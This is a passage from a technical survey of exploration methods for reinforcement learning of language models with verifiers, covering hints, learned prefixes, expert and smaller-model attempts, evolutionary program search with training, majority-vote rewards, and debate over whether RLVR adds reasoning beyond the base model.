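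A hint doesn't have to contain any of the solution. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy only the name of a technique, such as "generating functions", and varies the technique between attempts. A small language model suggests two techniques per problem, without any check that they apply. With these hints and eight attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 48.9% on five math benchmarks, about the same as GRPO with 32 attempts (48.7%). Randomly chosen hints worked better than those ranked as most helpful, which suggests variety mattered more than the advice.

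### Learned openings

Training can also produce the openings. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (Xu, Chen and Chen, 2026) trains a pool of soft prefixes, which are short sequences of vectors placed before the prompt. The vectors take the place of words but need not correspond to any. Training changes only the prefixes, not the language model.

Without further incentive, all the prefixes might learn to produce the same kind of solution. The method, IMAX, therefore adds a reward based on mutual information, which measures how much a response reveals about the prefix that produced it:

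I(Z; Y | X) = H(Z | X) − H(Z | X, Y)

X is the prompt, Z the choice of prefix, Y the response and H the entropy. With two equally likely prefixes, H(Z | X) is 1 bit. If the response always shows which prefix was used, H(Z | X, Y) is zero and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the two prefixes produce indistinguishable responses, H(Z | X, Y) is still 1 bit and the mutual information is zero.

The last term is too hard to compute exactly, so a small classifier q learns to guess the prefix from the prompt and the response. The total reward is

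R + β log q(z | x, y)

where R is the verifier's reward, z is the prefix actually used and β is 0.01. Raising the classifier's confidence in the right prefix from 50% to 95% adds only 0.006, so a correct answer counts for far more. When every attempt in a group fails, however, GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies even such small differences, as it does with novelty bonuses.

A policy could earn this bonus by using a telltale phrase instead of a different method. To discourage that, Xu, Chen and Chen start the prefixes from written instructions for different approaches, such as setting up equations or splitting the problem into cases.

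With Qwen3-4B-Base, the reward raised the share of MATH-500 problems solved within four attempts from 57.6% to 69.2%. Ordinary GRPO on the full model also reached 69.2%, but with three to six times the training compute. A test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model casts some doubt on the role of variety. A single prefix gives the classifier nothing to distinguish, yet the model scored 58.6% with one prefix, compared with 60.0% with two and 58.4% with four.

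### Solved examples and extra attempts

The policy's own solutions to other problems can also give an attempt a better start. When every attempt at a problem fails, *XRPO* (Bamba, Fang and colleagues, 2026) looks up two similar problems that the policy has already solved and puts their verified solutions in the prompt for the next attempts.

XRPO also decides which problems deserve more attempts. Each starts with four, and later rounds distribute the rest in proportion to a score:

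score = s × (tₙ₋₁ ÷ √n − tₙ ÷ √(n + 1)) + λ√(ln(1 + T) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of attempts at the problem so far, s is the standard deviation of their rewards, and T is the total number of attempts in the round. The values of t come from Student's t-distribution, which statisticians use for small samples. The first term estimates how much one more attempt would narrow the confidence interval for the pass rate. The second term, weighted by λ, is an exploration bonus for problems with few attempts.

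With λ = 0.1, T = 64 and a 95% confidence interval, a problem with two passes in four attempts scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. A problem with four failures has s = 0, so it scores only the bonus of 0.10 and gets a third as many further attempts. The allocation therefore favors problems that the policy can already sometimes solve, and relies on the solved examples to help with the others.

When XRPO added examples during training, Qwen3-1.7B solved an average of only 4.2% of the problems it had been failing. The trained model was then tested without examples on three math competitions. It averaged 35.1% on single attempts, compared with 33.2% for GSPO, a variant of GRPO. With a majority vote over 32 attempts, it solved 45.6% of the problems, compared with 41.1% for GSPO, a difference of four problems out of 90.

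XRPO also increases the advantage of correct attempts that the policy was unlikely to write, by at most half. This has no effect when every attempt passes, because the advantages are then zero.

### Expert attempts inside a group

When a policy almost never succeeds on its own, another source can supply a successful attempt. In *Can David Beat Goliath?*, Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions that require several searches, where one document reveals what to look for next. With few attempts per question, the models rarely found the right documents, so they learned to stop searching and answer from memory.

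For the first 50 updates, DAVID-GRPO puts one successful expert attempt into every group and fills the rest of the group with the policy's own attempts. If only the expert attempt in a group of five earns a reward, that attempt gets an advantage of +2 and each of the others gets −0.5. The whole run uses only four expert attempts, repeated across updates.

With DAVID-GRPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave exactly the right answer to an average of 22.6% of questions across six benchmarks, compared with 11.9% for the best competing method with the same number of attempts. Most of DAVID-GRPO's lead probably came from the expert attempts. When the competing methods received the same four expert attempts, the best reached 20.4%, against 22.0% for DAVID-GRPO. In a related test, the model scored zero without the expert attempts.

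The method also reuses the policy's own partial successes. If no attempt in a group earns the full reward, the software cuts off the best one after the last search that found a needed document, and the policy continues from there. Without this step, the average fell from 22.0% to 20.0%.

### Smaller models as explorers

The other model can be weaker than the policy. In *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was less accurate than the 8-billion-parameter version on a single attempt but solved more AIME problems when given 32 or more attempts. They explain that a smaller model differs from a larger one in a consistent way throughout an attempt, so it can follow a different approach coherently, whereas temperature adds unrelated changes at each token.

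In S2L-PO, a small model writes all the attempts at first, and its share then falls steadily to zero by the middle of training. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with attempts from a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 23.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.0% for GRPO alone. When the researchers filtered the small model's attempts so that they were no more varied than the large model's, the score fell to 14.7%.

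This control supports the explanation, though the filtering may also have removed useful solutions. The smallest model also gave the largest number of distinct final answers, but this is weaker evidence because each problem has only one correct answer, so the extra ones must be wrong.

### Variety without high entropy

Attempts can remain usefully varied even as the policy becomes more certain of each token. *RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) first trains a model on successful and failed attempts at tasks that need several tool calls. Each attempt starts with a marker for high or low reward, so the model learns to behave differently after each marker. During reinforcement learning, the software picks a marker at random for each attempt. When the trained model is in use, the software always supplies the high-reward marker.

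Late in training, this method had the largest average gap between the highest and lowest advantage in a group, 3.58, even though token entropy fell from 0.079 to 0.037. With ordinary supervised training followed by GRPO, entropy rose from 0.037 to 0.216, but the gap was only 3.22. Attempts can differ even when token entropy is low, because a policy can be nearly certain what to write after each of the two markers and write something different after each.

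Zhong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the variance of the rewards in a group of G attempts:

expected variance ≥ ((G − 1) ÷ G) × p(1 − p) × ε²

Here p is the share of attempts with the high-reward marker, and ε is the difference in average reward between the two markers. With eight attempts split evenly between the markers and ε = 0.6, the bound is 0.079. If the markers don't affect the model's output, ε is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. In the experiments, adding markers didn't help a model that hadn't been trained on them.

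With the full method, Qwen2.5-7B completed 85.0% of the tasks, compared with 73.8% after ordinary GRPO from the same starting model. Judging by the percentages, the test had 80 tasks, so the difference is nine tasks. Some of the variety comes from deliberate failures, which provide a contrast with successful attempts but are not new solutions.

### When the policy did not write the attempt

GRPO's ratio ρ corrects only for changes in the policy since it sampled an attempt. If the attempt came from another source, training is off-policy, and an exact correction must weight the attempt by its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the source.

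If a small model writes a solution in 10% of its attempts and the policy writes it in 0.1%, the weight is 0.01. The exact correction therefore removes most of the benefit of borrowing a rare solution. The correction is also unstable for long attempts. If the source gives each of 500 tokens a probability 5% higher than the policy does, the weight is about one in 40 billion.

Leaving out the correction keeps the signal strong, but the policy is then updated as if it often wrote the solution. Han and colleagues accept this and set the correction to 1 for expert attempts. *Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does the same. Its method, which promotes words such as "However" at uncertain sentence boundaries, still had the highest average in all four of the paper's comparisons, by 1.1 to 2.8 points.

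Other methods limit the mismatch. Beliaev masks borrowed tokens out of the gradient, but the policy still trains from positions it might never reach alone. Lee and colleagues add a training term that makes successful hinted attempts more likely without the hint. S2L-PO gradually shifts exploration from a small model to the policy being trained, and without this shift, early gains turned into a decline. IMAX avoids the mismatch by keeping its prefixes in use after training.

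The methods also differ in what they need besides a verifier:

| Method | Needed before training | Needed when using the model |
|---|---|---|
| AdaPrefix-GRPO | A solution to every training problem | Nothing extra |
| Technique hints (Lee and colleagues) | Another model to suggest techniques | Nothing extra |
| IMAX | Written instructions for different approaches | A learned prefix |
| XRPO | A way to find similar problems | Nothing extra |
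| DAVID-GRPO | A few expert attempts and the documents each question requires | Nothing extra |
| S2L-PO | A smaller model from the same family | Nothing extra |
| RC-GRPO | Successful and failed attempts with markers | The high-reward marker |

XRPO comes closest to needing only a verifier, but it can help with a failed problem only after the policy has solved others. AdaPrefix-GRPO can start with a problem the policy has never solved, but in Beliaev's experiments DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, wrote the solutions, so the policy's own exploration alone cannot explain the new successes.

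## Evolutionary search combined with training

A policy can also start from its own earlier attempts. Evolutionary search stores those that score well and prompts the model to improve them, so a series of smaller changes can produce a solution that the policy would almost never write in one attempt. Some systems keep the model's weights fixed throughout the search, while others train the model on what the search finds.

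### How the loop works

An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, usually programs, and repeats four steps:

1. Select one or more candidates from the population.
2. Put them in a prompt with their scores and ask the model for a better version.
3. Run the verifier, which rejects invalid candidates and scores the others.
4. Add the new candidate to the population. When the population is full, keep the candidates that score well or differ from the rest.

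Suppose a record-breaking program is ten improvements away from the starting program, and the model finds each improvement in 1% of its attempts. Finding all ten in a single attempt would take about 10²⁰ attempts on average. If the population stores each improvement as it appears, the search takes about 1,000 attempts. As with other forms of partial credit, this works only if every improvement raises the score.

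Keeping only the highest-scoring programs is risky because the best program so far may not lead to better ones. *HELIX* (Su, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measures how much each program differs from its nearest neighbors. Suppose program A scores 0.9 with a difference of 0.1, B scores 0.7 with a difference of 0.6, and C scores 0.6 with a difference of 0.5. B beats C on both measures, so C is discarded first. Neither A nor B beats the other on both, so both are kept.

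Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) run this loop with fixed weights, so anything learned during the search is stored only in the database and the prompts. FunSearch divides its programs into separately evolving populations, called islands, so that one early success cannot take over the whole search. AlphaEvolve prompts a set of Gemini models to edit a parent program and includes other earlier programs for reference. It raised the best known sum of radii for 26 circles packed in a unit square from 2.634 to 2.63586.

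### EvoTune: training on pairs of programs

In *Algorithm Discovery with LLMs*, Surina, Mansouri and colleagues (2025) added training to a FunSearch-style search. Their method, EvoTune, looks for programs that solve optimization problems well. In bin packing, for example, the program chooses a bin for each incoming item to use as few bins as possible.

The database stores every valid program with its score, which depends on how far the program's solutions are from optimal. Each prompt contains two high-scoring programs, their scores and a short task description that encourages the model to look for what makes one program better than another. The model writes several responses to each prompt.

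At regular intervals, the software turns these responses into training data. It splits the valid responses to each prompt into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half, then randomly pairs responses across the halves. It also pairs invalid responses with valid ones, and discards pairs whose better program is too weak. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

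EvoTune helps preserve variety in two ways. Each round of training restarts from the base model and uses good programs from the whole search, including early ones. EvoTune also changes the KL term in DPO. If training has multiplied a response's probability by u, ordinary DPO assigns the response a credit of ln u, whereas EvoTune assigns −1/u. Raising u from 2 to 10 adds 1.61 in ordinary DPO but only 0.4 in EvoTune, so there is less to gain from concentrating probability on one success. In a test on bin packing, EvoTune's formula produced better programs and a greater number of distinct scores.

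The table gives the average optimality gap of the 50 best bin-packing programs, over ten runs. Lower is better.

| Model | Search alone, 22,400 programs | EvoTune, 16,000 programs | EvoTune, 22,400 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.35 | 4.11 | 3.73 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 3.60 | 3.40 | 3.12 |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 3.33 | 3.32 | 3.18 |

EvoTune matched or beat search alone while using 29% fewer programs, and it had a smaller gap than search alone on two other problems. The comparison does not count the compute used for training, and an average over 50 programs is a less demanding test than the score of the single best one. Surina and colleagues report that nearly every training run raised the average score, but improving the top programs took more careful tuning.

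### ThetaEvolve: training at every step

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) trains the model after every batch of new programs. Its database holds up to 10,000 programs, compared with 70 in OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve. Runs with the small database improved faster over roughly the first 20,000 programs and then nearly stopped improving, while runs with the large one continued to benefit from its greater variety.

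At each step, the software selects 32 parent programs and puts each in its own prompt with its score, a description of the task and instructions for editing. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, which makes 512 new programs. Their scores are as follows:

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Contains no edit in the required format | −0.4 |
| Leaves the parent program unchanged | −0.3 |
| Produces a program that crashes or times out | −0.2 |
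| Produces an invalid solution, such as overlapping circles | −0.1 |
| Produces a valid solution | Its value on the task |

ThetaEvolve also penalizes copies of any other program in the database. Without this penalty, the policy could earn a high reward by repeating the best program so far, since most real changes to a strong program make it worse.

On some tasks, all valid scores lie close together, so the software rescales them to widen the gaps before computing advantages. Suppose that, for one prompt, two valid programs score 0.94 and 0.95 and an invalid one scores −0.2. GRPO gives the valid programs nearly equal advantages of 0.70 and 0.72. If the software maps the range from 0.90 to 0.96 onto 0 to 3, their rewards become 2.0 and 2.5, and their advantages become 0.48 and 0.91. GRPO then updates the weights, and the next step begins.

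Wang and colleagues compared this with the same search without training, using three runs of each. The circle-packing results were:

| Model and method | Steps | Average sum of radii | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, search alone | 600 | 2.0991 | 2.2491 |
| ProRL-1.5B, search and training | 200 | 2.3498 | 2.5225 |
| Distill-Qwen3-8B, search alone | 100 | 2.6359541 | 2.6359834 |
| Distill-Qwen3-8B, search and training | 65 | 2.6359840 | 2.6359857 |

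The 8-billion-parameter model beat AlphaEvolve's score of 2.6358628 both with and without training, so the improvement did not depend on training. The two best runs differ by only 0.0000023. The verifier allows overlaps of up to 0.000001, and shrinking all 26 radii by that amount to remove them would lower their sum by 0.000026, more than ten times the difference between the runs.

Several later systems, including HELIX and a newer version of AlphaEvolve, have reached the same value to six decimal places. Circle packing with 26 circles is therefore no longer useful for comparing strong methods.

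Training made a clearer difference where there was more room to improve. With training, the smaller model did better using a third as many steps. On an autocorrelation problem, where lower is better, the larger model's best result was 1.493 with training and 1.508 without.

Training did worse than search alone when every attempt started from the original program, because the model had no intermediate programs to build on. Rewarding edits only for correct formatting did not help either, so the gain from training came from more than learning the format. A model trained on circle packing also made faster progress on other problems than the original model did, which suggests that it had learned something general about improving programs.

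### Why one best solution differs from a high average

EvoTune and ThetaEvolve use fairly standard training objectives. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* that such objectives suit a policy that people will use repeatedly. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains on one problem and keeps only the best solution found, so the average quality of the attempts doesn't matter.

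Suppose the task is to speed up a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor, and the record is 2,000 microseconds. The reward is inversely proportional to the running time and equals 1 when a kernel matches the record. One policy matches the record every time, so its average reward is 1. Another produces a 1,900-microsecond kernel in 1% of its attempts and fails otherwise, so its average is about 0.01. Ordinary training strongly favors the first policy, even though it never breaks the record and the second has a 99.4% chance of doing so in 512 attempts.

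TTT-Discover therefore gives most of the weight to the best attempts. Leaving out a KL penalty, the advantage of an attempt with reward R is

A = e^(βR) ÷ (average of e^(βR) over the group) − 1

The setting β determines how strongly the best attempts dominate. For four attempts, the advantages are:

| Reward | Reward minus the mean | TTT-Discover, β = 2 | TTT-Discover, β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.99 |
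| 0.8 | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.94 |
| 0.9 | +0.05 | +0.08 | −0.53 |
| 1.0 | +0.15 | +0.32 | +2.46 |

At β = 20, training discourages even the second-best attempt. A β this high can make early training unstable, while a low β gives almost no signal late in training, when the rewards are close together. The software therefore adjusts β for each starting solution to limit how far the weighting can move the policy.

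The choice of starting solution also favors the best outcome. The software selects the stored solutions with the highest values of

Q + c × P × √(1 + T) ÷ (1 + n)

Q is the best reward from any attempt that started from the solution, whereas earlier methods of this type used the average. P is larger for solutions that rank higher, n is the number of times the search has expanded, or built on, the solution or its descendants, T is the total number of expansions, and c sets the weight of exploration. With c = 1 and T = 99, a solution with Q = 0.9, P = 0.02 and 49 expansions scores 0.904. An untried solution with Q = 0.8 and P = 0.015 scores 0.95, so the search tries it next.

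Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran 50 steps of 512 attempts with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, at a cost of about $500 per problem. On a kernel from a past competition, they tested what each part contributed:

| Training objective | Starting point | Fastest kernel (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| TTT-Discover's, with adjusted β | Stored solutions | 1,203 |
| TTT-Discover's, with β fixed at 2 | Stored solutions | 1,484 |
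| Average reward | Stored solutions | 1,986 |
| No training | Stored solutions | 2,061 |
| TTT-Discover's, with adjusted β | Always from scratch | 5,274 |
| Average reward | Always from scratch | 5,329 |
| No training | Always from scratch | 5,352 |

The best human kernel took 1,371 microseconds. Training on the average reward produced a kernel only 4% faster than the one from search alone, while training on the new objective produced one 42% faster. Without stored solutions, neither objective helped much. The comparison covers one task and uses the best kernel from each run, so luck may account for some of the smaller differences.

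The competition's organizers pointed out that the winning kernels store intermediate values at low precision. The rules allow this, but it could cause numerical errors in a full application that the verifier does not test.

In mathematics, less of the success came from training. On a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955, TTT-Discover improved a bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876, where lower is better. But sampling 25,600 independent attempts from the model before this training had already given 0.380906. On another problem, the second autocorrelation inequality, TTT-Discover fell short of AlphaEvolve's record.

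Like ordinary GRPO, the method learns nothing from an all-fail group if the reward is pass-or-fail, so it requires a graded score.

Longer training does not always help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found that performance on code tasks with detailed rewards peaked after one or two training steps and then declined. It attributes the difference from TTT-Discover to having more detailed rewards, but it also used plain GRPO and only 320 attempts, against 25,600 for TTT-Discover, and either could be the reason.

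### When the candidates are research ideas

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (January 2026), Si, Yang and colleagues tried both search and reinforcement learning to find ideas for improving language model training. A model proposes an idea in words, a coding model turns it into changes to a program, and the software runs the experiment on GPUs and uses the result as the idea's score. The two tasks were training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve math problems within a time limit and shortening the pretraining of a small language model.

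The search started with a batch of new ideas. Later batches were at first split evenly between combinations of ideas that had beaten the baseline and new ideas that had to differ from earlier ones. The share of new ideas then gradually shrank.

On the math task, the search reached 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for the GRPO baseline and 68.8% for the best entry from students in a Stanford course. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found the winning method in the second round after the initial batch by removing GRPO's clipping and probability ratio and then tuning the settings. Each score is the highest accuracy a run reached on the same validation set. The search tried hundreds of ideas on that set, so 69.4% probably overstates the method's accuracy on new problems.

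On the pretraining task, the search cut the time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, still much slower than the human record of 2.1 minutes. It also beat sampling the same number of ideas independently. Only Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better ideas as the search went on, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 tended to stop improving early.

The researchers then used the same experimental results as rewards to train Qwen3-30B with GRPO. On the math task, the average score of the model's ideas rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, but the best score in each round showed no upward trend. On the pretraining task, two simple ideas made up 51 of 128 proposals at first and 119 of 128 by the end. One replaced a normalization layer with a similar one, and the other averaged the model's weights over several checkpoints.

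Much of this is due to the reward, which is 0 for an idea that fails to run. A safe idea that always runs and scores 50% therefore has a higher average reward than an ambitious one that scores 70% but runs only half the time. Ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, and the model's reasoning became shorter during training.

The search used stronger models than the training did, so the results don't directly compare the two methods. The reinforcement learning also started every attempt from the same prompt, without a population to build on. ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover also did poorly under that condition. Si and colleagues briefly tried adding earlier ideas to the prompt and penalizing similar ones, but they saw no clear gains in the first rounds and stopped.

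### Written notes in place of training

Search without training can also learn from experience if the model keeps notes. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the training from TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve and added two sets of notes. One set contains practical lessons from errors and successes. The other contains the ideas behind changes that raised a score, so that the model can apply them to other programs. The same model writes and uses the notes.

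The table gives the best results with gpt-oss-120b inside TTT-Discover's search:

| Problem | Search alone | Search and training | Search and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's problem (lower is better) | 0.380945 | 0.380876 | 0.380862 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.505966 | 1.50287 | 1.502745 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.953682 | 0.9591 | 0.960784 |

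Notes also did better than training in the other six comparisons, which used 8-billion-parameter models, and they needed about one-sixth as much computation and took roughly half as long. Liu and colleagues took the training results from the original papers rather than repeating the runs, so differences between runs may affect the comparison. In one case, their search without training or notes reached 0.9474, higher than both ThetaEvolve's trained result (0.9469) and the original paper's result for search alone (0.9434).

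These results weaken the case for training during a search. Earlier comparisons held the number of attempts equal, which favors training because each trained step uses more compute. Notes and training could also work together, but this study did not combine them. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) reduces the compute needed for training by updating only a small model that suggests changes, while a larger model with fixed weights carries them out.

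### EVOL-RL: selection by majority vote

In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) apply selection and variation to the policy's own behavior. Their method, EVOL-RL, stores no candidates between steps and needs no reference answers. It builds on TTRL (Test-Time Reinforcement Learning), which treats the most common answer in a group of attempts as correct and rewards the attempts that gave it.

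In the earlier group of eight attempts, five answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 40. TTRL gives the attempts that answer 12 a reward of 1 and the others 0, so their advantages are +0.375 and −0.625 respectively, before any division by the standard deviation. If the correct answer is 15, training makes it less likely, as with EMPO, and the next vote is even more likely to choose 12.

EVOL-RL keeps the vote but also rewards novelty among attempts on the same side of it:

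| Attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gives the majority answer | 0.5 to 1 |
| Gives another answer | −1 to −0.5 |
| Gives no valid answer | −1 |

The software measures similarity by comparing embedding vectors of the attempts' reasoning. An attempt's novelty is

1 − (average similarity to attempts on the same side + highest similarity to any attempt) ÷ 2

EVOL-RL rescales these values separately for majority and minority attempts, so the most novel attempt in each group gets the top of that group's reward range and the least novel gets the bottom. Because the ranges do not overlap, a majority attempt always gets a higher reward than a minority one. EVOL-RL also uses Clip-Higher and an entropy bonus.

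GRPO can still reinforce a minority attempt when agreement is weak. If rewards average 0.75 for attempts with the most common answer and −0.75 for the rest, the group's mean reward falls below −0.5 when less than a sixth of the attempts share that answer. A novel minority attempt with a reward of −0.5 then has a positive advantage. In the example with five votes out of eight, the same attempt has a negative advantage.

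The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without their answers:

| Method | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0% | 32.4% | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| TTRL | 16.7% | 16.7% | 4.6% | 18.5% |
| EVOL-RL | 20.6% | 40.9% | 17.1% | 42.0% |

After training with TTRL, the model solved the same five AIME 2024 problems in all 16 attempts and never solved the others. Across two model sizes, three training sets and five benchmarks, EVOL-RL beat TTRL by an average of 5.3 points with one attempt and 11.8 points with 16.

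How much novelty helped depended on the training problems. When the model was trained on MATH-500, removing novelty lowered pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%. When the training problems came from AIME 2024, removing novelty lowered pass@16 only from 40.9% to 35.6%. Removing the entropy bonus instead had a larger effect, lowering it to 31.4%.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how often at least one other attempt was right when the majority was wrong. Between steps 40 and 105 of training on MATH-500, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% with TTRL and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with EVOL-RL. Variety therefore makes it more likely that the attempts include a correct answer, but the vote still rewards the wrong majority, and nothing in the reward identifies the correct attempt.

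A verifier removes that problem. When the researchers replaced the vote with correct answers and kept the other parts of EVOL-RL, pass@16 was 12.7 points higher than with ordinary GRPO on AIME 2024 and 9.0 points higher on AIME 2025.

### ReSI-Math: the model guides, the verifier decides

A model's judgment can still be useful if it only guides the search. *ReSI-Math* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searches for better solutions to math problems. The model first makes 16 attempts at each problem, and the software keeps two correct and two failed ones. The model comments on their strengths and errors, and these comments help determine which attempts to combine. The model then reads two of the attempts, without being told whether either is correct, and writes a new solution. A rule-based verifier checks the final answer. The process runs for three rounds with the model's weights fixed.

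When Qwen3-VL-8B combined a correct attempt with a failed one, 272 of 621 new solutions (43.8%) were correct. This is weaker evidence of repair than it seems, because picking one of the two original answers at random would be right half the time. A correct solution built from two failed attempts would be stronger evidence. ReSI-Math counts such cases as recoveries, but the 43.8% excludes them.

The model wrongly accepted 33 failed attempts and rejected 35 correct new solutions. Such errors can waste effort, but unlike a wrong majority in TTRL, they cannot make a wrong answer count as correct.

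After the search, the researchers train the model on one problem at a time, using new attempts and the verifier's rewards. They choose the problem with the highest value of

p(1 − p) × D × V

Here p is the share of attempts that are correct, D measures how much the answers disagree, and V is the share of responses with a readable answer. After each stage, the method retests the remaining candidates and chooses the next problem. If the model never solves a problem directly, p is zero and so is the score, even if the search has found a solution. The method therefore leaves out the problems where search would add the most to ordinary sampling.

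Training on three problems in sequence raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average on four benchmarks from 53.2% to 55.0%. Training on a single chosen problem gave 54.2%, compared with 53.3% for a random one. These gains are small, and the researchers used 192 of the test problems to choose which checkpoints to report.

Training on one problem could also undo progress on another. The model solved the first problem in all 16 attempts after training on it, but in only 8 of 16 after training on the second. Retraining on the first problem restored its score to 16 out of 16, but its score on four related versions of another problem fell from 64 out of 64 to 23.

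## Whether training finds solutions the base model lacked

Training can raise a model's single-attempt accuracy just by making it produce more often the correct answers it already produced occasionally. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does more than this. To find out, they usually sample hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem from both the base model and the trained model, and compare which problems each one solves at least once.

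### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their trained versions on math, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and math problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points when each had 128 attempts per problem. In one of the team's own training runs, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts kept falling.

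A base model might reach some of these answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems where fewer than 5% of attempts were right. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six. Results were similar in coding, where guessing is much harder because a program has to pass every test.

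Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token. A low value means the model gives the text a high probability. On two AIME problems, the base model gave the trained model's responses perplexities as low as those of its own most typical responses. The researchers conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already in the base model's distribution.

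Perplexity is weaker evidence than the pass@k curves because it averages over the whole response. If a 500-token solution has a perplexity of 1.20, lowering the probability of one decisive token to 0.001 raises the perplexity only to 1.22, even though the base model would then almost never write that solution.

Raising the group size from 8 to 32 improved the trained model's pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. The trained model also scored lower after its temperature was raised until its entropy matched the base model's. Distillation, which trains a model on the written solutions of a stronger one, did raise pass@k at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation, unlike current RLVR, brings in new reasoning.

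### Solutions gained and lost

Language models compute token probabilities with the softmax formula, which never returns exactly zero, so every finite response has some probability both before and after training. In this strict sense training cannot add or remove solutions, so the dispute has to be about which solutions turn up within a given number of attempts.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, start from this argument and record which problems each model solves within a fixed number of attempts. Most comparisons allowed 1,024 to 8,192 attempts per problem, but the one for OLMo-2 allowed 256.

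| Trained model | Both models solve | Gained (only trained model solves) | Lost (only starting model solves) | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

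Losses exceed gains in every row. For Phi-4 and OLMo-2 the difference is small enough to be sampling luck, but the difference between 175 losses and 48 gains is too large for that.

The results varied by task. On hard graph-coloring problems, ProRL (version 1) solved 96% with one attempt per problem and its base model solved 12%, but both solved all of them with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed by 30% to 40% with 1,024. On a task called boxnet, ProRL still led by 49% to 35% after 16,384 attempts. Wu and colleagues had first adjusted the checker to accept the base model's unusual answer formats, so learning the expected format explains less of that lead than it otherwise might.

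Rewarding correct answers does not inevitably cause the losses. Wu and colleagues prove that an exact solution to the KL-penalized objective multiplies the probability of every correct response to a problem by the same factor, which is at least 1, so pass@k could never fall. Real training differs from this ideal because it uses only a few samples per problem and changes made for one problem affect others.

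Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset in two ways, with supervised training on written solutions and with RLVR. Supervised training raised the share of Minerva problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) from 63.2% to 66.9%, while RLVR lowered it to 55.1%. With a single attempt, RLVR scored higher, at 40.8% compared with 36.0% for supervised training.

### What a run of failures can establish

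Suppose a model fails n times in a row. If its success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate that the failures leave plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate | Equivalent to one success in |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% | 22 attempts |
| 256 | 1.2% | 86 attempts |
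| 8,192 | 0.037% | 2,735 attempts |

Small improvements can look like new abilities. If training raises the chance of success per attempt from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts rises from 23% to 92%. The problem will often count as newly solved, even though the base model would have solved it after about 1,000 attempts on average.

The sampling settings may also make some solutions look "lost" in the evaluation when they are still in the model. Yue, Wu and their colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 95% and discards the rest. If the usual first step has a probability of 94% and an alternative has 6%, the sampler keeps both. If training shifts them to 96% and 4%, the alternative's chance of being sampled drops to zero, although the model still gives it a probability of 4%.

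### Three meanings of "new"

Much of the disagreement comes from using "new" in different senses. In the weakest sense, a solution is new if training has made it much more likely. The graph-coloring result is an example, and nobody disputes that RLVR has this effect.

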